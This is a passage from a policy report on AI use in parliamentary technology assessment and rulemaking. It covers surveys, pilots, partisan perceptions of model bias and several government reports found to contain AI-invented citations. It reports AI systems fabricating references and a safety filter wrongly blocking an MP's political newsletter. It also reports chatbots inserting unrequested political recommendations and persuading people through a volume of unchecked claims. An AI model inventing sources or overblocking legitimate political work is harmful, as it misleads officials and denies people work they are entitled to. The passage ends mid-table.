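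Foresight practitioners elsewhere give a similar account. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), produced with the OECD, reports how 167 experts in 55 countries use AI. They valued it mainly for saving time on repetitive, labour-intensive work. Many doubted the quality of the output, partly because it contained invented facts and partly because they thought that models draw on existing knowledge and struggle to look ahead. The concern about looking ahead is less convincing now that the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, at least when someone else supplies the questions.

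### Parliaments

COSAC (2026), the conference of the EU parliaments' committees on European affairs, ran the broadest survey, with replies from 36 parliaments and chambers. Of these, 27 used at least one AI tool, four were considering doing so and five had no plans to. The most common uses were drafting or summarising documents (18), research (16) and translation (14), and 11 mentioned transcribing debates or meetings. Only five used AI to analyse legislative proposals, the closest of these tasks to technology assessment.

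Of the 33 parliaments that answered a question about benefits, 24 said they had seen time savings in drafting or research. Some answers on benefits look more like hopes than observations. Latvia's parliament listed cost efficiency as a benefit it had observed, although it had not adopted any AI tools. Denmark's parliament also listed it, but said the benefits were not yet known because the tools were so new. The parliaments agreed more on the risks, with 26 of the 33 naming accuracy or reliability as a main one.

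Davies (2026), the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, gives a more detailed account of the UK Parliament's experiments in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*. One was in the Table Office, which handles members' written questions to ministers and had recently been receiving as many as 500 a day, compared with a historical average of about 300. Developers spent several months on a tool to edit the questions automatically but made little progress, and the office decided to reduce the number of rules it applied to questions instead. The work did produce a search tool that compares questions by meaning and makes duplicates much easier to spot. It saves some staff time, but accounts of how much vary.

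Two of the British experiments are closer to technology assessment. House of Lords staff have developed a trial tool that summarises the written evidence sent to select committees, and they plan to test it with the committees. The Commons research service tried an assistant, built on Microsoft's Copilot, that searches its internal files. It took little effort to set up and gave promising results. Staff rebuilt a similar assistant for the parliament's contact centre after it began answering in French for no obvious reason.

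Copilot also caused problems that a test of accuracy would have missed. Late in the trial, staff realised that it might show users confidential documents through old sharing links, and they paused the full rollout. Its safety filter, which blocks text that looks like political advocacy, stopped one member of parliament from writing a newsletter. The filter is sensible in a product sold to the general public, but parliaments do political work, and a briefing on a contested technology could plausibly trigger it too. Jahnel and colleagues had warned that parliaments would come to depend on foreign suppliers, and in this case a supplier's default setting limited what a legislator could write.

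Surveys of official tools also miss private use. AlgorithmWatch asked Germany's digital ministry for the prompts that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had typed into chatbots. The ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent an hour or two a day using them to structure his thoughts.

### Agencies that write rules

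The clearest plan to use AI to write regulations comes from the US Department of Transportation (DOT). ProPublica reported it in January 2026 from department records and interviews with six staff. DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that President Trump was "very excited about this initiative" and called DOT the "first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Zerzan wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said that Google's Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft, and that "we want good enough". Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no such plan at other agencies, and two were sceptical of DOT's claim to be leading the way.

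More than 100 employees watched a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025. The presenter asked the audience for a subject, typed in keywords, and got a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a rule it plans to make. One employee said it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and that most of a rule's preamble was "word salad" anyway.

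The preamble is where an agency explains the danger it is addressing, its evidence and why it rejected the alternatives, so it is the part of a regulation closest to a technology assessment. If a model writes the preamble after officials have settled on the rule, the analysis cannot have influenced the decision, and its use is at best symbolic. The 30-day target makes this more likely, since gathering new evidence on pipeline safety, for example, would usually take longer.

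One employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. No rule written this way is publicly known to have taken effect since, though the department might not disclose it. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are left to check the drafts.

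Evidence of results at other agencies is also thin. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal. The Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, wanted to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A team member pitched a tool called SweetREX to the housing department, but Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns against such uses, could not find out whether anyone had used it.

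Agencies use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to classify commenters as supportive, opposed or neutral. DOT sorts comments by subject and sentiment. This saves reading time, but one engineer's comment pointing out a calculation error can matter more than thousands of form letters, and a count of opinions would give it the same weight as each letter. Sorting by subject is more useful because it could send the engineer's comment to the right person.

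Former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with AI, because the law requires agencies to show reasoned decision-making and nobody can fully explain how a model reached its conclusion. Newhouse (2026) reports similar worries about whether agencies could explain and defend their decisions in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The legal risk probably depends on how an agency uses the tool, since courts mostly judge the reasons an agency gives and the evidence on record, however its staff drafted the rule. A rule is vulnerable if nobody at the agency can say why a figure is there, as it would have been before AI, but it should be fairly safe if officials can defend every claim in its preamble.

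### Guidelines for the work

TAB wrote its own rules on AI use in November 2025 (TAB, 2025). In July 2026, a group at Stellenbosch University in South Africa proposed five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026, *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*). DOT issued a policy for its staff in August 2026 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026).

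| | TAB | CRAFT principles | DOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the result | Whoever uses it; only humans can be authors | A named person for each decision | A qualified employee, for final documents |
| Checking | Always, against several sources | Against original sources, with specialists where needed | The employee reviews and validates the results |
| Disclosure | In the document; unchanged AI text marked | Fuller when AI affects the substance | Public list of AI uses |
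| Keeping prompts | No rule | No rule | Deleted after seven days |
| Off limits | Unchecked text, automated evaluation of expert reports, AI agents with access to staff accounts | Nothing outright | Unauthorised tools |

TAB's rules also cover the expert reports it commissions, so a contractor cannot hand in an unchecked AI draft. Staff may use AI for research, text analysis and drafting as long as someone checks the output, but other restrictions might help explain why TAB has saved so little time. Staff may upload copyrighted material only with the owner's permission, which rules out many journal articles. The ban on agents covers any tool that logs in to a password-protected service for its user, which a tool would have to do to search many literature databases. These are reasonable legal and ethical choices, but TAB's finding on time saved partly reflects them.

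The CRAFT principles put more emphasis on independence from the tool. Fourie and colleagues want institutions to remain able to do the work without a model, and to choose their models and infrastructure deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, which would have been useful advice for the UK Parliament. They also argue that disclosure makes a policy more legitimate only if the other four principles have already been applied. This seems right, since disclosing that AI wrote a chapter doesn't make the chapter correct. Fourie and colleagues disclose that they used AI themselves, including for the first draft of their summary table.

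They compare a language model to a calculator, but a calculator does not choose which facts go into a summary. They also do not say how much checking is enough, which will be the practical question for any office with a deadline. They do not test the principles on any real policy work.

DOT's requirement for human validation is sound, but its rule on records could undermine it. Employees must move anything that counts as an official record out of the AI tool and into the proper system, while the prompts and outputs left behind disappear after a week. A lawsuit over a rule usually comes months later. By then, a lawyer who wants to know what the model was asked will depend on whether somebody thought to save it. (The published order gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so human review evidently does not catch everything.)

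### Pilots judged by their own staff

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people assessing tools that they use or manage. They are well placed to see where a tool fails. The problem with old sharing links in Copilot emerged only in real use, and it took people who write for parliaments to see why an unrequested recommendation was a serious fault.

Time saved is much harder to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reviewed claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector. According to Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, the institute found that studies mostly counted time or money and ignored the quality of the service, that few followed a tool over a long period, and that some had industry involvement or published only their good results.

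Assessment offices face less commercial pressure, but their staff still have interests. Analysts may underrate a tool that could replace them, and managers who bought it may overrate it. Davies has seen different groups describe the same project in different terms, and has drafted a plan to prevent this. Under the plan, the developers, the users and a manager agree before a project starts on what the problem is, whether it needs AI and what benefits they expect. Such a plan would have made the Norwegian finding easier to interpret, because it would have recorded what the staff expected.

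Pilots also go out of date quickly. By summer 2025, more than 6,000 British civil servants were using Redbox, a chatbot the government had built for them. By October, the government was winding it down because commercial products had caught up. A year-long evaluation might well describe a tool that is no longer available.

The EPTA offices could get better evidence by running a trial together. Each of the fourteen full members would choose six short papers from its programme and draw lots to decide which three to write with AI. Staff would log all their hours, including checking. Readers from different parties would then mark the papers without knowing which ones were written with AI. With 42 papers in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in hours or marks. Staff could also record whether anyone in parliament used each paper, which none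 of the pilots covered.

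## Keeping the analysis trusted by opposing parties

In most of these pilots, an office's own staff judged whether the AI-assisted work was good enough. Before a risk analysis can affect a law, members of opposing parties have to believe it too. The danger is politicisation, in which people treat an analysis or its author as belonging to one party, fairly or not. The old offices guarded against this with procedures that involved people from each side. AI could do much of the work in those procedures, but part of their value came from who took part. The parties have also begun to argue about the AI models themselves.

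### Five safeguards and their AI versions

| Safeguard in the old offices | AI version | What an office would lose by relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split board | Members from both sides also approve the choice of model | Little, if members still decide |
| Panel of opponents | Models argue each side's case | Knowledge that only the opponents have, and their word that the office heard them |
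| Options without recommendations | A standing instruction, plus a check for recommendations that slip in | An author who knows which wording a party will resent |
| Sign-off by all groups | A model predicts each group's objections | The commitment of members who have approved a text |
| Published review | The office publishes a model's review with the prompts | A reviewer with a reputation to lose |

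The board split between the parties would carry over best to an office that uses AI, because its members would also have to agree on which model to use. Members probably should not write the model's instructions. OTA's early trouble came partly from board members who placed their own aides on the staff, and a member could gain similar influence much more easily by adding a sentence to the instructions.

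Some evidence supports using simulated opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports a study in which 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans gave their own views on environmentally friendly shopping and guessed the other party's. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by about one and a half standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats much less. A chatbot playing a Republican reflected Republicans' views far more accurately than Democrats' guesses did. An analyst could use such a bot to find objections she had not expected.

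Simulated groups can be too uniform, though. Jahnel and colleagues cite research in which the opinions models generated for a group varied less than those of the real people. A panel is often most useful when a member departs from her side's usual view or knows something unpublished, such as the National Security Agency's own reason for using polygraphs, which a model working from published studies would probably have missed.

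Models can also argue against each other in front of a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two AI debaters defended opposing statements for three rounds, and neither could concede. Human judges corrected their judgements through the debates, but weaker AI models acting as judges did not. So an office might let AI argue both sides of a technical question, as long as people decide which side is right.

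A model can easily be told to offer options without recommending one, but TAB's chatbots made unprompted political recommendations. A preference can also show in how a report describes the options, as Blair admitted it did in OTA's reports. An office could test for this by asking readers from each party which option they think the author favours. If most of them name the same one, the draft needs rewriting.

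Predicting a group's objections might shorten the meetings of TAB's rapporteurs, but it would not commit anyone to the text. An automated review has a similar weakness, because nobody vouches for it the way Gibbons's reviewers vouched for the missile defence paper. It would still be worth publishing beside the human reviews, but it should come from a different developer's model than the analysis did, since models tend to prefer their own output.

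### The argument that no analysis is neutral

All five safeguards assume that an analysis can be fair to both sides. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, a 2010 article in Issues in Science and Technology, Richard Sclove explained why he thought OTA gave a false impression of objectivity. OTA routinely judged technologies by their effects on values such as efficiency, economic growth, health, the environment and national security. Sclove asked why it did not also routinely consider work satisfaction, parenting, race relations or the power of companies over their workers. He objected that OTA failed to explain its values and arbitrarily favoured some over others, not that it had them.

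Philosophers have made the argument more general. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) extends the argument to language models and adds that inaction is not neutral either. For example, a model that declines to discuss whether to ban a pesticide helps whoever prefers the current rules. The paper recommends approximating neutrality where that is useful.

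In *Breaking the myth of neutrality*, Delvenne and Parotte (2018) argue that assessment offices should stop claiming neutrality and make their political identities explicit. They think offices would then win active support from politicians who share their commitment to democratic, knowledge-based policy, and would know who their adversaries were. As evidence, they point out that claiming neutrality did not save OTA or the Flemish institute. They also concede that right-wing parties may be right that assessment offices sometimes lean left, and say they know of no accusations that offices lean right. Gibbons left OTA in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser, which probably made OTA look more partisan.

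This evidence shows that a reputation for neutrality is not enough to protect an office, but it doesn't show that an office would be safer without one. An office that treats some parties as adversaries could hardly ask them to approve its reports, and that approval is TAB's strongest protection. The advice would suit a campaigning institute better than an office that every party pays for.

A more moderate reply is to keep the commitment to serving all parties while openly discussing the disagreement over values. In *Ethics in Technology Assessment*, a 2020 exchange of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, the director of science policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that the two are compatible and that showing where a report depends on value judgements makes the debate over it fairer. A professor at Arizona State University was more doubtful and asked whose ethics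 should prevail.

For divisive subjects, Sclove proposes a "multipartisan" assessment that sets out several value positions and involves ordinary citizens. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that OTA had too few channels for public input. In 2008 a forum brought together 74 people from six American states, in person and online, to consider technologies that enhance human abilities. By the end, the share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks had fallen from 82% to 66%. The forum cost roughly $500,000, compared with $700,000 to $1.4 million for a typical OTA study.

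AI could make part of this easier. An office could ask each party which harms and benefits matter to it, assess the same evidence against each list, and present the results side by side. If the lists favour the same option, the committee learns that the choice doesn't depend on which party's list it uses. If they favour different options, the committee can see that the parties disagree about values and stop arguing about the evidence. The simulation of AI policies by Barnett and colleagues, in which the recommendation changed with the weights, is a rough model for this.

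Giving each side its own column works only for questions of value. Whether a missile shield would stop missiles was a question of fact, so using that format would have made Carter's paper less honest.

### How partisans see language models

The public's suspicions of a language model also extend to an office that uses it. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested these suspicions by putting 30 political questions to 24 models. More than 10,000 Americans then compared pairs of anonymous answers and made 180,126 judgements of their slant.

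Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the language models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that readers thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of them.

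When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, the answers expressed more ambivalence and readers found them more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. This is encouraging for a technology assessment office because the instruction is easy to add, but the modest increase in interest suggests that the instruction would not remove the suspicion.

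The study measured perceived slant, and readers could mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The researchers think this does not explain their results, because most of their topics were conflicts of values that facts cannot settle. But a risk analysis contains many factual claims, so an office that adjusted its text until nobody saw slant might remove true statements.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turned perceptions like these into a definition of neutrality. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose 80% of a ban's supporters and 40% of its opponents approve of one draft, 66% and 64% approve of a second, and 50% of each approve of a third. The third draft is discarded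 because the second has higher approval from both groups. The second then counts as neutral because its gap is 2 points, compared with 40 for the first.

The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans, who rated answers to questions on 20 divisive issues. The answers included the default ones from five companies' models, ones that argued for one side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs. The balanced answer most often came out as neutral. Approval of it differed by less than 5% between the sides on average, and was less than 10% lower than people's approval of an answer that took their own side.

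By default, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, as the older models had. Grok did not, although its lean varied by issue. The researchers grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party. That approach would suit technology assessment, where the opposing sides might be farmers and water suppliers.

The raters judged whether an answer was fair to their side, not whether it was accurate, so a balanced paragraph of false claims might still win their approval. They were also members of the public reading a short text and, unlike legislators, had no votes to defend.

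Opponents can undermine trust in a model quite easily. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind with truthful arguments. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that its training data favoured the other party and saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Among those who saw this warning, 22.1% abandoned their view, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning, and the average change of mind was 28% smaller.

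The warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, and its effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. A milder message, that models have biases their makers try to correct, did less damage than the partisan warnings. This suggests that an office should disclose a model's general faults before an opponent describes them in partisan terms. The strongest warning made people write and argue more, which is better for a committee than silence.

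### Persuasion without accuracy

The opposite danger is that both parties trust an analysis that is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change Britons' views on policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win bonuses. Compared with a conversation about something else, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale and AI moved them by about 13.

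AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also largely unable to tell which claims were inaccurate, and the share of false claims had almost no relationship to their sense that their partner had made things up.

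These systems were told to persuade, an instruction an assessment office would not give. The effect also mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a committee often votes within days of a briefing, possibly before the effect has faded.

The finding also suggests that a forty-page annex that a model wrote in a minute could win agreement because of its length, while leaving opponents too many claims to check. An office could limit the length of AI-assisted reports and have an expert check every claim that supports an option. Because the experiment changed speed and length together, it does not show whether limiting length alone would be enough.

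Experience with a system doesn't reliably teach people when to doubt it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they followed an assistant that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. In an experiment with feedback, participants also relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% to 65%).

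Readers of a technology assessment get almost no feedback on its accuracy, because the harms it describes may take decades to appear. Legislators could use an AI system for years and become comfortable with it without learning whether it was any good. An office should therefore not treat growing trust among members as evidence of quality. It could supply some of the missing feedback by including short-range forecasts in each report and publishing how they turned out.

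### The US order on "woke AI"

If readers cannot detect inaccurate claims, much depends on who controls the model, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two conditions for the language models US federal agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

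Most people would accept these aims in principle, and the perception studies give Republicans some grounds for complaint. But the order's only example of dogma was one side's ideas, which made neutrality sound like a partisan demand. Hall, who researched perceived slant, also points out in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid censorship.

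The guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was less combative and left DEI out of the neutrality rule. Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must ask a supplier for its acceptable use policy, technical documentation on the model, resources for users and a way to report violations. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared the result to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

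By autumn 2026, agencies were applying the order differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had drafted a contract clause that banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that language. It asks suppliers for "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual and objective (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and can suspend the model's use at any time.

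The clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The next day, a Pentagon official told purchasing staff that compliance with the White House's principles was mandatory and gave them templates for enforcing those principles. So a supplier might face different wording from two parts of the government.

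The guidance covers executive agencies, so it does not bind Congress or its support agencies. But they would probably buy the same commercial models, and Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against neutrality tests whose methods are opaque. Democrats might therefore distrust a model that has passed the administration's tests, and Republicans might distrust one that hasn't. A new office that used a model shaped to please the White House would also restore some of Congress's dependence on the executive branch, which OTA was meant to end.

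### When the model's maker has a stake

Companies have their own interests too. TAB's 2026 programme includes a study of the risks of AI agents, and any leading model that helped with it would probably come from a company that sells agents. Because the company chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward, its model might describe agents a little more favourably without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could also tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models.

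An office could easily check for this kind of bias. It could give a model the same evidence of harm several times, attributing the product to the model's maker, to a rival and to a company in another industry, and compare how serious the model says the harm is. AlgorithmWatch used a similar method, changing only the politician an answer was for. Similar ratings would not show that the model mentions every harm, because the test supplies the evidence.

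Using a rival's model does not solve the problem for a report about AI as a whole. All the large makers would gain from light regulation, and a company that expected to cope with strict rules better than its competitors might gain from those. The office could run an open model on its own computers. The General Services Administration's clause distinguishes "fully open" models, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the model, from "open-weight" models, whose makers publish only the model's internal numbers. Either kind would prevent a supplier from changing the model halfway through a study, but outsiders could inspect the training data and code only if the model were fully open.

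For reports on AI, the office should probably also leave more of the judgement to people. AI could find and sort the literature, while human authors decide which harms to include and how serious they are. This would take longer, but a report on AI companies would be very easy to attack if an AI company's product had drafted it.

### Designs that an office could adopt

The first option is to use several models from rival makers and print their answers together. *Embracing Contradiction* lists this among its ways to approximate neutrality. Combinations of models have done well in forecasting tests, but researchers have not tested how opposing parties would respond to a report built this way.

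An office should not let readers choose which model's analysis they see. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could pick a fact-checking chatbot, 88.8% of liberals took the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives the right-leaning one. Such a choice would give each party its own analysis. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since four of the five that Stray and colleagues tested leaned the same way. Disagreement is more useful because it shows analysts what to check more closely.

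Publishing prompts and logs is only a proposal, but it would let opponents check whether the office had asked a loaded question. Because a model's answers vary, the office should run each important question perhaps twenty times and publish the spread of answers. It would have to keep members' private enquiries out of the logs, since publishing them would reveal members' plans and discourage them from asking.

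Having both parties set the questions together has the longest record. TAB's rapporteurs have chosen topics by consensus since the 1990s, and users of the Nebraska aquifer chose what a model of it should examine. Neither case involved a language model, but Stray and colleagues found that people approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to neutral questions on the same issue. So it should help if the parties agree on the exact wording of the main prompts as well as the topic. This would perhaps take the rapporteurs one extra meeting.

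Reviewers nominated by each side are the best substitute for a panel of opponents, but also the hardest to arrange well. OTA's board had to withdraw from choosing advisory panels because its involvement made the office look partisan. As a compromise, each party could nominate several qualified reviewers, and the staff could pick from both lists. Each reviewer would sign a short published statement of what they had checked and what they still disputed.

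No experiment has compared this design with ordinary expert review. The Italian policymakers liked AI syntheses that experts had reviewed, but they did not know who the experts were. Researchers could give legislative staff from both parties the same AI-assisted brief and vary only the reviewers: an unnamed expert, two named experts, or two experts, one nominated by each party. They could also plant an error in some copies to see whether readers are less careful with the versions they trust more.

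## Errors in official AI-assisted reports, and which old failures would recur

Since 2025, outsiders have found references to nonexistent studies in several governments' documents on health, welfare, immigration and AI itself. The governments' own reviewers had missed these errors. Language models often invented such references, especially before they could search the web. Officials or contractors sometimes admitted using AI, and in other cases the evidence of its use is circumstantial. The governments' responses to the discoveries also show how much anyone had relied on the sources.

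### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of why so many American children have chronic illnesses. It was a risk analysis of sorts, covering diet, pesticides, microplastics and overprescribed medicines, and Kennedy called the science behind it "gold-standard". A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, from the US news outlet NOTUS, reported that seven of the assessment's 500 or more sources did not seem to exist. One was a paper on teenage anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who told NOTUS she had not written it.

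The reporters also found real papers that the commission had misread. It cited a review as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but one of the review's statisticians said her team had only compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo. The commission also cited a study of college students when discussing children's sleep.

The White House press secretary did not say whether anyone had used AI on the MAHA report. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) mentions a Washington Post finding that some of the report's web addresses contained "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT users have seen in its output. The string very probably came from ChatGPT.

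The White House blamed "formatting issues" for the errors in the MAHA report. According to Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, it began replacing studies within hours and introduced new errors in the process. Some claims changed along with their sources. For example, the commission dropped a figure of 25% to 40% for overprescribing in mild asthma and wrote only that there was evidence of overprescribing. But its figures on teenage anxiety and depression were roughly right, and it could support them with a real survey.

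The policy went ahead despite the report's fake references. A spokesperson for the health department said that the report's substance "remains the same", and in September the commission published a strategy with 128 recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *MAHA Commission's 128 recommendations on kids' health* notes that the strategy repeated the four main causes from the May report. The commission did soften its position on pesticides, now calling the review standards for them "robust". Scientific American's *A 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Goes Easy on the Food Industry* reports that farm groups had complained about the first report. Their complaints seem a more likely reason for the change than the fake references, since the fake references NOTUS described were about mental health and medicines.

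### Deloitte's reports

In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte removed them and disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

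A month later, Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described similar problems in Canada. Deloitte's report advising a provincial government on its shortage of nurses and doctors had cited several fake studies under real researchers' names.

### South Africa

South Africa's draft national AI policy is the clearest case of fake references delaying a policy. The draft would have created a commission, an ethics board and a regulator for AI, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The cabinet approved it in March 2026 and the government published it for comment on 10 April. On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. On 25 April the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious,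 and Malatsi withdrew the whole draft on 26 April.

Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that two officials acknowledged using ChatGPT without disclosing it while editing the document, and that the department suspended them. Malatsi appointed seven unpaid outside experts to examine the policy and its evidence, while the department remained responsible for drafting. The department plans to publish a new draft in January 2027, nine months after the first.

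South Africa's home affairs department had the same problem that week with its white paper on immigration and citizenship, which the cabinet had also approved. The paper's reference list included references that AI had made up. The department's initial review suggested that someone had generated the list after the text was finished, since the text did not cite any of the references. The department chose instead to withdraw only the list and keep the white paper, TechCentral reported. It also moved to suspend two senior officials and hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT came out.

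### The teen pregnancy grants

In 2026 the US health department (HHS) set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, including a requirement to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. A lawyer for the organisations that sued looked up the seven articles the department had cited on the subject. She could not find five of them as cited, and two of those five seemed to be entirely made up.

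Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 19 August, bars the department from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. The references were only a small part of his reasoning, and he would probably have blocked the policy even if all seven articles had been real. He also found that the department had probably used terms too vague to follow, ignored evidence against abstinence-only teaching, and changed its position without explaining why.

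*Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (South Seattle Emerald, 2026) reports that the department cancelled 53 of the programme's 67 grants in June. Those grants stay cancelled for now, despite the ruling.

The department had written of a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, so there was little real research to cite. AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Tuquero that models are especially likely to invent a reference when a user asks them to support a specific point and no exact match exists. Technology assessments often meet both conditions, because a new technology has few publications and a committee wants a source for every danger.

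### Had anyone relied on the sources?

Losing a source changed the conclusions in few of these cases. Kennedy's commission kept its main findings, the Australian department kept its recommendations, and the South African white paper survived without a reference list. This suggests that most of the references were for show, which is symbolic use. The white paper is the best evidence, because nobody can have relied on a list that was added at the end. As the anxiety figures show, a claim with a fake source may still be true, and its author may have learned it elsewhere.

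The South African AI draft does not seem to be a counterexample. Malatsi withdrew it because the references had damaged its "integrity and credibility", and he did not say that any proposal depended on them. He had reason to worry about embarrassment in particular, since the draft was supposed to show that the government could regulate AI.

The references had legal consequences only in the American grants case, because an agency must be able to defend its reasons in court. Courts rarely ask a legislature for the evidence behind a statute. A fake source is therefore a greater legal risk to an agency writing rules than to a committee writing a bill, so agencies have a stronger reason to pay for checking.

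Outsiders found the errors in every case where we know who found them. They had a motive to look, as journalists, an academic and an opposing lawyer did, and the documents they checked were already controversial. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya 2026) listed five government cases in June 2026. That is a tiny number beside all the documents governments publish, but it includes only the cases someone discovered, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is. Checking a random sample would take little work. If a parliament's library looked up every reference in 200 randomly chosen official reports and found no fakes, it could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such reports contained any.

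Fake references will probably become rarer, because software can look up each one before publication. These checks would prevent embarrassment more than they would prevent errors. Kennedy's commission could have passed one and still misused the antidepressant review. Without fake references, readers would also lose an easy sign that nobody checked the rest of a report.

None of these documents came from a parliamentary assessment office. Kennedy could dismiss the errors because the president backed his commission, and Deloitte has many other clients. An assessment office has little to offer except its reputation, which took OTA about a decade to build.

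### Which of the old failures would recur

The first five rows below are among the main complaints about OTA that the Congressional Research Service collected. The sixth row describes how OTA and two European offices ended. The marks are judgements about an office that uses AI for much of its research and drafting.

| Old failure | With AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
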